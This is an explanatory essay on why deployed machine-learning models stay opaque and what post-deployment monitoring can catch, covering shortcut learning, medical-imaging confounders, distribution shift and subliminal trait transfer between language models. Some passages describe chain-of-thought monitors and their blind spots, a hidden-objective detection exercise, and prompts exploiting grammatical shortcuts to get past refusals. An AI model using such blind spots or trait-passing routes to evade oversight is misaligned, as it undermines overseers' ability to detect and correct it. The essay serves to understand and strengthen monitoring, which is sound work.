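# Why AI decisions stay opaque after deployment, and what monitoring can and cannot catch

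## What it means for a deployed model's decisions to be opaque

A machine learning model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into a score, a decision or a piece of text. Lenders use such models to rank loan applicants, hospitals use them to flag patients who may have sepsis, and software companies use large language models, fitted to huge amounts of text, to write code. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the rule a model follows by adjusting a large set of numbers until the model's outputs match past examples. The resulting rule combines statistical regularities, many of which nobody chose or knows about. A model's decisions are opaque to the extent that the people responsible for them cannot tell which regularities produced them.

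This matters more because a deployed model meets new cases every day, including some unlike those its builders checked, and its decisions affect people. Monitoring is the attempt to keep track of the model after release.

### From past records to live decisions

A lender that wants to predict who will repay might start with records of 100,000 past loans. Each record contains features, which are measurable properties of the case such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, and an outcome (also called a label), which here is whether the borrower repaid. The lender's engineers set aside a fifth of the records and fit the model to the rest, the training data. The model starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, and uses them to score the past applicants. An algorithm compares the scores with the outcomes, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats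 this until the error stops falling. The engineers then run the fitted model on the records they set aside. If it predicts repayment about as well there, they have some reason to think it learned general patterns rather than just memorising old cases.

The lender now connects the model to its website, and the model begins to score live data, the inputs it receives in real use. The test on held-out records gives only limited assurance about how the model will perform, because those records came from the same collection as the training data. A pattern that runs through the whole collection, whatever its cause, helps the model on the test as much as it did in training. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and web publications, also notes that no test can cover every situation a model will meet.

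One field in the lender's records notes whether an application came in through a partner company's app. Nobody at the lender regards the app as a reason to lend money, but the software logs the field automatically, and it went into the training data with everything else. Among the old loans, people who applied through the app repaid more often than other applicants with the same income and debt, so the fitted model raises the score of anyone who uses it. If the lender approves every applicant whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 90%, someone who would score 88% without the app and 91% with it gets the loan because they used the app.

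In that case the model relies on S, meaning that for at least some applications, adding or removing S while leaving everything else the same would change the decision. This reliance depends on the model's weights, which can stay the same even if the correlation between S and repayment weakens or disappears among borrowers.

### What counts as monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began holding workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems in April 2025 and published a report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. In the report, the post-deployment period starts when a system goes into "at least partial working operation", so it includes a trial run on a twentieth of the lender's applicants. The report defines monitoring as any type of measurement, whether continuous or occasional. A monitor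 is therefore any procedure that checks a deployed model using some record of its operation. Examples include a weekly chart of the approval rate and a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning and raises an alarm.

Rao and colleagues cover only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, not wider effects such as economic trends. They write mainly about generative systems but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too. They draw on 87 papers and on three workshops held in spring 2025, attended by 33 federal specialists, 26 outside specialists and 157 members of a larger consortium. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six kinds of monitoring, which cover whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps working, how people interact with it, whether attackers can exploit it, whether it complies with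 the law, and what large-scale effects it has.

Participants complained that no trusted standards exist for monitoring methods, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Teams struggle to set a baseline, to decide how large a deviation should trigger a review, and to tell when live data has drifted from the data the model learned from. The correct answers needed to check a model's outputs often come late, cost a lot or never come. People who monitor a system frequently cannot see the data behind it, its components or its reasoning.

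The workshop quotations come from notes, not recordings, and the reviewers catalogued what practitioners and researchers find hard. Their catalogue supports the claim that these obstacles are widespread, but it does not measure how often a given monitor misses a given fault.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

People usually call this difficulty the black box problem. Legge (2026), in an explainer for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, writes that people can see what goes into an AI model and what comes out, but not what happens in between, and that this becomes serious when models review loan applications or assign hospital beds. The image is apt, but it covers several different situations. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three of them.

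Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A lender may refuse to disclose its model because competitors would copy it or applicants would game it. If the lender bought the model, the vendor may refuse to disclose it even to the lender. Disclosure, whether voluntary or required by law, removes this kind of opacity.

Even after full disclosure, a model's decisions would remain opaque to people who lack the expertise to interpret the material. A rejected applicant given the code and all the weights would usually have no idea what to do with them. Training helps, as does an independent specialist who can read the material for the applicant.

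Burrell's third kind of opacity comes from scale, and it affects specialists too. How severe it is depends on the model. If the lender uses a simple formula that multiplies each of ten features by a weight and adds up the results, an engineer can read the weight on S directly. If the lender uses a thousand decision trees whose votes add up to a score, S may appear in hundreds of branches and matter in each only when income, debt and age fall in certain ranges. The engineer can inspect any single branch and still not know what S does overall. A language model has billions of weights and no field called S. The equivalent of S is a pattern in the wording of a text, and its influence runs through many weights that also serve other purposes, so no one can turn the weights into a list of reasons, even with access to all of them.

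These kinds of opacity compound one another. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise, described by Shah and colleagues, in which teams tried to find an objective hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. This is only one exercise, but a company that rents a model from a developer is ordinarily in a similar position. Its staff face the full problem of scale with less material than the developer has, and disclosure only partly solves this.

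### Whether decisions go wrong, and why the model makes them

People who ask for a model to be monitored may want to know whether its decisions are going wrong or why it makes them. Answering one question often doesn't answer the other.

Ordinary software tends to crash when it fails. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning systems "fail silently", meaning that they keep running but make wrong decisions. The researchers held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One participant recalled that their team took a few months to notice that a data-processing filter had discarded a quarter of its data. Another team noticed that its model was raising more false alarms, but needed two busy weeks to trace the cause to a changed setting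 where source data entered the system.

The two questions can have opposite answers for the loan model. As long as the partner's app keeps attracting reliable borrowers, approvals that depend on S turn out well, and a check on repayments shows no problem even though the model relies on S. If a recession comes and borrowers of all kinds start to default, the same check will flag a problem that may have nothing to do with S.

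People working on the same model do not always share a standard for judging whether it is going wrong. Leest and colleagues found data scientists who called a model correct if its predictions matched the true rate in the population, while managers judged the same model by whether it triggered the number of actions they wanted.

Research on language models makes a similar distinction. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it functions as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes tests of whether a monitor can also identify causes. The experimenters make a controlled change in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question, and then check whether a monitor can identify the change as the reason for the new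 behaviour. They can grade the monitor because they planted the cause themselves. In the lender's case, nobody planted S, so nobody can grade a monitor on finding it until someone has found it by other means.

### Six records

Every monitor has to work from records that the system or the world leaves behind. There are six such records, and not every model supplies all of them.

| Record | For the loan model | For a language model |
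|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The fields of each application, S among them | Prompts, documents, results from tools |
| Outputs | Scores, approvals, refusals | Answers, and actions such as commands on a computer |
| Outcomes | Repayment or default, months or years later | Whether the code worked or the advice was right, if anyone checks |
| Explanations | A feature attribution, which assigns each field a share in the score | The model's reply when someone asks why it answered as it did |
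| Written reasoning | None | The chain of thought: text the model writes before its answer |
| Activations | The numbers computed between input and output, if the model is a neural network | The same, many millions of them for a single reply |

In practice, teams mostly monitor the items at the top of this table. In the focus groups of Leest and colleagues, teams in six of the seven sessions tracked summary figures on their models' predictions, such as the share of positive ones, and five tracked figures on the inputs during use, such as how many fields arrived empty. Only four tracked outcomes. The study's catalogue of what teams capture also includes the running time of data jobs, the freshness of tables and the delay before a model responds, but no measure of which features a model relies on. The sample is small, and participants described their habits without showing their dashboards,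 so some teams may do more than the catalogue suggests. Still, a lender that tracked everything in the catalogue would know within hours if the field for S began to arrive empty, but could go years without learning that its loan decisions depend on that field.

Teams often choose what to record based on what data is available. Naveed and colleagues note that outcomes are frequently missing while a model runs, so engineers watch for shifts in its inputs and predictions as a stand-in for its accuracy. Participants in the NIST workshops called the danger in this the "streetlight effect", after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

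Language models offer more to inspect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can give a monitor the model's actions, outputs, chain of thought and activations, and that the monitor is now commonly a language model itself. The value of these records can change from one generation of models to the next. Taylor and colleagues, who test leading models for the UK institute before release, found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) concludes that written reasoning will become harder to use for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, though it measures this with two proxies that it calls imperfect.

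### Why a set of monitors may miss something

There is a general argument that no fixed collection of monitors can promise to expose everything a model relies on. It has four steps.

1. Models decide partly by correlations that nobody listed.
2. Some of these correlations arise, or change in value, after release.
3. Each monitor records only part of the process that leads to a decision.
4. If a correlation leaves no distinguishable mark in a record, nobody can find it from that record.

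So any fixed set of monitors may miss some of the model's reliance.

Models use unlisted correlations because the fitting algorithm keeps whatever reduces the error. This includes shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Deleting a suspect field does not reliably help, because the model can use a proxy, another feature that carries information about the deleted one. For example, if the partner's app rounds incomes to the nearest thousand, the model can use the rounding in place of S.

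The conditions a model was tested under can also change after release. The partner may open its app to a different group of people, which changes the mix of applicants, or app users may stop being better borrowers than everyone else. Tests run before release cannot measure these later changes.

People who build monitors support the claim that every monitor is partial. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Shlegeris, Steinberger, Zaremba and co-authors, 2025) says that reading a model's reasoning lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed, as do all other known methods of oversight. OpenAI also grants that each known method has blind spots. These judgements come from experience and concern language models. The point is easier to see directly with the loan model, where a list of approvals leaves out repayments and a list of repayments leaves out the model's weights.

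The fourth step is a matter of logic, which the loan model can illustrate. If, in some month, every applicant from the app has a salaried job and every other applicant is self-employed, two different versions of the model can give every applicant the same score. One adds three points for S, and the other ignores S and adds three points for a salary. The lender would approve the same people and collect the same repayments with either version, so the month's log of inputs, outputs and outcomes would be identical. No analysis of that log could show which version the lender ran.

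S can also leave marks that are too faint to detect. Suppose a lender handles 5,000 applications a week and approves about 60% of them, and S turns one refusal into an approval for every thousand applications. This raises the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, but chance differences in who applies each week typically move it by about 0.7 points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000). The lender would have to pool about 240,000 applications, or 48 weeks' worth, just to shrink the chance variation to the size of the effect, and the mix of applicants would have to stay the same throughout.

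Activations pose a different problem. They include the intermediate results of the model's computation, so they may well contain traces of a correlation, but a monitor cannot use those traces if no known method can read them. This is Burrell's opacity of scale again. What counts as "distinguishable" in the fourth step can therefore change, because a better method can reveal a correlation in a record that engineers have stored for years.

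For any fixed set of monitors, there may be a correlation that the set misses. It does not follow that some correlation escapes every monitor anyone could build, or that S in particular cannot be detected. Only experiments can show how many correlations go unfound and how much harm they do. In the month when salary and S coincided, an engineer with access to the model could have tested S if she had thought of it. She could have made up one application, salaried and not from the app, varied the salary and S separately, and seen which of them moved the score. With forty fields in an application, she could test them all in an afternoon. A language model has no such list of fields, so somebody has to suspect a feature before anyone can test for it.

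## Correlations that models learn in training without anyone choosing them

To work out which features to suspect, we first need to know how they get into a model. Fitting algorithms work from correlations. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) defines a correlation as any observed relationship in which two quantities tend to change together. One may cause the other, something else may drive both, or the match may be chance. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Moonlight, for example, can predict the tides fairly well, but by that definition the correlation is spurious, because the phase of the moon drives both and dimming the light would not change the tides.

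A feature can be both a shortcut and a proxy. S is a shortcut because it predicts repayment in the old loans but has no meaningful connection to a borrower's ability to pay. If the partner advertises its app mainly to students, S is also a proxy because it correlates with age.

### Who decides that a correlation is spurious

The definition of a shortcut depends on the words "meaningful connection", which researchers interpret differently. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine learning papers and found that researchers often don't use the statisticians' causal test, which is whether changing one quantity changes the other. Training data are fixed once collected, so nobody can run that test on them. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds up on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm.

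Sometimes all four tests give the same result. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia model, described by Zech and colleagues in 2018, that had learned to detect the metal token technicians place on a patient before taking an X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position carried some information about how common the disease was at each hospital. The token has nothing to do with lungs, no doctor would diagnose from it, relying on it would mislead the model at a new hospital, and the resulting errors could harm patients.

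In other, harder cases, the correlation is real but useless for the model's job. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink recorded an expert judgement, possibly based on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. But a clinic would want the model to help doctors make that judgement, before they had marked the lesion.

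A postcode can predict repayment accurately on new data, year after year, and still be harmful to use because some of its accuracy comes from the information it carries about ethnicity. The lender, its regulator or the law has to decide whether the accuracy outweighs the harm, because no calculation on the loan records can settle that.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows the same difficulty in text. If the people who write restaurant reviews like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with another subject usually doesn't change the verdict, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The word "not" may appear equally often in good and bad reviews, and so not correlate with the verdict, even though adding it to a sentence flips the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will correlate with the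 label to some degree, so picking out the dangerous correlations from a list requires knowledge of the subject matter.

Discarding unstable features is not always best. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a 2023 paper, proves that under certain conditions a model can use stable features to learn how an unstable one behaves in a new setting, and so improve its predictions there. An engineer with access to a model can test whether it relies on such a feature, but deciding whether it should requires considering the task, the place and the people affected.

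### Why training favours shortcuts

The simplest reason models learn these correlations is that the legitimate features are incomplete. Income and debt do not fully predict who will repay a loan, so a model can reduce its error by using other fields. But models also use shortcuts they do not need. The standard example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels partly by whether the background is grass or sand, although the animal's shape is enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why this happens in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using a problem with one feature that predicts the label perfectly and another that only correlates with it.

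The same problem can be set up with loans. Let x be a measure of spare income that is positive for every borrower who repaid and negative for every borrower who defaulted. Let S be +1 for applications from the app and −1 for all others, and suppose S has the same sign as x for most borrowers but not all. The model computes a score, a·x + b·S, and approves anyone whose score is above zero. Many choices of the weights a and b would classify all the past loans correctly. A max-margin classifier uses the weights that leave the widest gap between the dividing line and the nearest past borrower. Equivalently, it uses the smallest weights that give everyone who repaid a score of at least 1 and everyone who defaulted a score of −1 or lower. Researchers study this classifier because gradient descent, the usual step-by-step fitting method, approaches it under some conditions if it runs long enough.

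In the simplest version, x is exactly +1 or −1. For borrowers whose outcome matches S, a + b must be at least 1, and for the exceptions, a − b must be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are a = 1 and b = 0, so the classifier ignores S completely, even if S matches the outcome 99% of the time. Correlation alone therefore does not explain the cows and camels example.

Real cases differ in difficulty, and this changes the answer. A large group will usually contain some close calls, while a small group may contain none. Say that among the many borrowers whose outcome matches S, the closest calls have x = 0.5 (for those who repaid) and −0.5 (for those who defaulted), while among the few exceptions the closest are at 2 and −2. A rule that uses only spare income now needs a = 2, so that 2 × 0.5 reaches 1. A rule that also uses S can manage with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6:

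- for the closest matching borrower who repaid, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1;
- for the closest exception who repaid, 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1.

The size of the weights (the square root of a² + b²) falls from 2 to 1, which doubles the gap, so the max-margin classifier uses S. Suppose a reliable borrower with x = 0.5 applies from outside the app. Her score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the lender refuses her, although a classifier that used only spare income would have approved her.

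Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew and prove bounds on its effect. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions alone without using S, divided by the size needed to separate everyone without it. In the example, r is 0.5 / 2, or a quarter. The weight on S must lie between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. When r is below a quarter, the lower bound is positive, so the classifier cannot ignore S. As the correlation gets stronger, the exceptions get rarer, so r shrinks towards zero and the lower bound rises towards 1. The proof assumes that larger groups need larger weights. The researchers observed this pattern in handwritten digits and small photographs. They suspect it occurs because larger samples contain more hard cases, but they do not prove it.

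Stopping training early has a similar effect, even in the simplest version, where the max-margin classifier ignores S. The first steps of gradient descent push each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the outcome. If S matches 90% of outcomes, its weight gets a push of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for spare income. Later steps undo this, but they shrink as the errors shrink. After t units of training, the influence of S relative to spare income falls only as 1 / ln t, so halving the relative influence that remains after 1,000 units requires training for about a million units.

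To check that this happens in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a set of images in which an added feature agreed with the label exactly half the time. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new hard cases, so the geometry stayed the same, yet networks trained on the lopsided set relied more on the added feature. The theorems themselves cover only linear models on deliberately easy tasks, and the researchers expect further causes in large networks. (*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, a 2022 paper, reuses the two-feature problem to test methods for estimating accuracy without outcomes.)

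### Equal test scores, different rules

In the toy problem, the data and the fitting method push the model towards S, but often they don't push it towards any particular solution. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

They illustrate this with an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the growth rate of cases is the number of people each patient infects per day minus the reciprocal of the number of days a patient stays infectious. If patients infect 0.5 people a day for 5 days, the rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If they infect 0.4 a day for 10 days, it is 0.4 − 0.1, also 0.3. The early case counts fit both descriptions equally well, but under the standard equations about 23% of the population is ill at the peak in the first and about 40% in the second.

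D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of those numbers. On ordinary photographs held out from training, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

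The copies can also differ in which shortcuts they use. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. Nobody had chosen either result, and the ordinary test did not show the difference.

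Medical models varied too, though the evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin model seemed to differ in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would explain, but D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

A test set drawn like the training set cannot expose these differences, because two models' accuracies can differ by no more than the share of cases on which the models disagree. Suppose one version of the loan model uses salary and another uses S, and they disagree on 100 of the lender's 20,000 held-out records. Their accuracies are then at most half a percentage point apart, and they are equal if each version is right on 50 of the 100. If the two versions later disagree on 30% of live applications, the gap could reach 30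 points. A larger test set from the same source would measure the small gap more precisely but would not reveal how large the gap could become on live applications.

A shortcut that appears in all the records is worse, because it raises the test score. The lender could instead run stress tests, which check how a model behaves on particular groups, on altered inputs or on data from elsewhere. But someone must first choose which groups, alterations or places to test.

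### What X-ray models learned

The best-documented cases come from medical imaging, because researchers could check hospital records to see what else the images contained. Most of these studies report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detected fractures in hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The dataset contained 23,602 X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. From the same images, other models could identify the scanner (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). These details correlate with fractures because hospitals treat patients differently when they suspect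 one. The hospital records predicted fractures better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89.

To find out what the fracture model was using, the researchers built test sets in which patients with and without fractures increasingly resembled each other:

| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
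| Also matched on scanner, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than chance. The random sample was about as small as the others, so sample size does not explain the drop. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on an earlier hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer details to match on, but the result suggests that a model can learn to detect fractures and does not have to rely on scanners.

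COVID-19 detectors are a more extreme example. Many teams trained them on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from a public collection, gathered largely from journal figures, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Their models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

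Heat maps of influential pixels highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, so the team tested these markers by swapping them between one positive and one negative image. The swap raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

Testing at another hospital helped here, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can also miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well in the new images as in the original ones. If infection rates differ by sex in both places, a model that uses sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital. So some of the performance that remained there may not have come from the lungs either.

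Later work suggests that careful data collection removes some of these cues. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described models trained to detect particular shortcuts. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts. *The Case for Local AI Development*, published in 2026, still lists shortcut learning among the limits of software that reads the X-rays of former miners in southern Africa.

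Some proxies are invisible to experts. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models that predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. The researchers looked for the cue but never identified a feature that explained the result. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference. In most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and some signal remained even when the team shrank the image to 4 × 4 pixels.

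A lender can at least delete the field for S, but a hospital cannot remove race from an image if nobody knows which features reveal it. However, Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, so their results don't show whether a model trained to find disease relies on the same information. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and the models fairer, as one would expect if the models had been relying on race.

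The finding also does not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found in 2022 that models using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well at other institutions but race poorly. Their limited success with race seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups.

### Shortcuts in large language models

Models still learn shortcuts from larger training sets. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its topic. If training questions about one topic usually share a grammatical pattern, the pattern itself can influence the answer. In the study, prompts that exploited this reliance also got past models' refusals of harmful requests. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because outsiders cannot check those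 models' training data, and the study did not include models that reason before answering.

Models that act as agents can learn shortcuts that affect their actions as well as their text. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned by trial and reward to call a tool, such as a search engine, in response to an incidental cue, whether or not the task needed the tool.

Text has no list of fields to test, so *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns that should not matter to the task. The model reads batches of training examples without their labels and writes each pattern as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Another model then edits texts to test whether a pattern changes the classifier's decisions. Searching this way takes much less work, but it finds only patterns that the first model can detect and describe.

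### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some correlations in training data have no wording to notice. Language models now write much of the material that other language models learn from. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears to have nothing to do with it, and they named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

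1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, say cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers.
4. They train a "student" on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says cats.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Engineers often adapt a large model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on best at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and concluded that the adapters were responsible. Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). They tuned the size of the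 training steps separately for each rank and found that the simplest adapters passed on the trait most strongly. With about 25,800 number lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, against 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. More data also strengthened the effect, as did other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point. The effect is therefore not limited to adapters, and common precautions can make it worse.

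Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on context matters more for monitoring. In one experiment, the student learned from number lists that followed its usual opening instruction, which identified it as Qwen, an assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. When asked about animals after the same instruction, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without the instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A tester who left out that routine instruction would have missed most of the effect.

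*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives part of the explanation in geometric terms, treating a model's weights as a point in space. The teacher is a small distance ε from the original model in a direction d, which corresponds to its love of cats. The student starts at the original model, and training on the number lists moves it by a small step u. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by |u|² − 2ε(u·d), where u·d measures how far the step goes along d. If the step goes even slightly in that direction and is short enough, the student ends up closer to the teacher and picks up some of its preference along with its numbers. The formula does not show that the step will go that way, but Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that it does, under suitable conditions, when teacher and student start from the same weights.

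Experiments with small models support the idea that a shared starting point matters but isn't essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than every control did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had received their original training data in a different order, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 percentage points.

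Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lies in how often the biased teacher used each number. They made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, and these lists kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. The frequencies act as a proxy for the teacher's preference for cats. Somebody with an unbiased model's lists for comparison could detect that the frequencies had shifted, but would have no obvious way to tell that the shift reflected that preference.

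Skills can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student model trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. When training adjusted only some of the student's weights, its accuracy rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the counting training, did not improve.

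## Correlations that arise or change after release

A deployed model's weights are usually frozen, so nothing it processes in use alters them. Correlations can still form or change after release because they are properties of the data. If borrowers, the economy or the lender's own terms change, the link between S and repayment may strengthen, fade or reverse while the model's reliance on S stays the same.

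Developers also periodically replace a model's weights, often using records of live use to train the new ones. Even when the weights stay the same, a language model's behaviour can follow regularities in its input, which includes much more than the user's latest question.

### When the world changes

Statisticians describe changes in the world with three quantities. If X stands for a case's inputs and Y for its outcome, P(X) is how common each kind of input is, P(Y) is how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. A model that predicts risk is an estimate of P(Y|X), fitted to old records. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of shift:

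- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. If the lender's partner starts advertising its app to students, more students will apply, but a student with a given income and debt is as likely to repay as before.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the mix of inputs among cases with the same outcome, stays the same. More patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer.
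- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a hospital that intervenes earlier than the one where a model was trained, so fewer of its patients deteriorate after showing the same readings.

Dolin and colleagues use the term concept drift only for cases where P(X), the distribution of inputs, does not change. Other researchers use it more broadly, which is convenient because the inputs and their relationship to the outcome often change together.

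Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1% of its patients have the disease. In January the same frozen model flags 5% of patients. Suppose that 5% do have pneumonia by then, and that in both months 80% of pneumonia patients have a cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. In August, patients with both pneumonia and a cough make up 0.08% of the total and patients with only a cough make up 9.99%, so about 0.8% of coughing patients have pneumonia. In January the two groups make up 4% and 9.5%, so the figure is about 30%. A model fitted in August will tend to underestimate the probability that a coughing patient in January has pneumonia, even though the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

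A model's exposure to concept drift depends partly on its data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) observes that changes in P(X) dominate in computer vision, because people label different images consistently, whereas changes in P(Y|X) are common in tables of records, which leave out variables that affect the outcome. Loan applications are such records. If the partner stops checking its users' bank accounts before letting them apply, S will mean something different, but no field in the application will show the change.

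*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early warning system, before and after COVID-19 arrived in the spring of 2020. Three weeks before each health system's first case, 9% of patients triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, 21% did. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so its counts cannot show whether the relationship between patient data and sepsis, P(Y|X), had changed or the model was correctly flagging more sick people.

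Smaller changes can also matter, and it is hard to guess which ones will. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When the number of BNP tests (a blood test for heart strain) changed at one hospital, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. Two other hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive version of another heart test, troponin, with no detectable shift.

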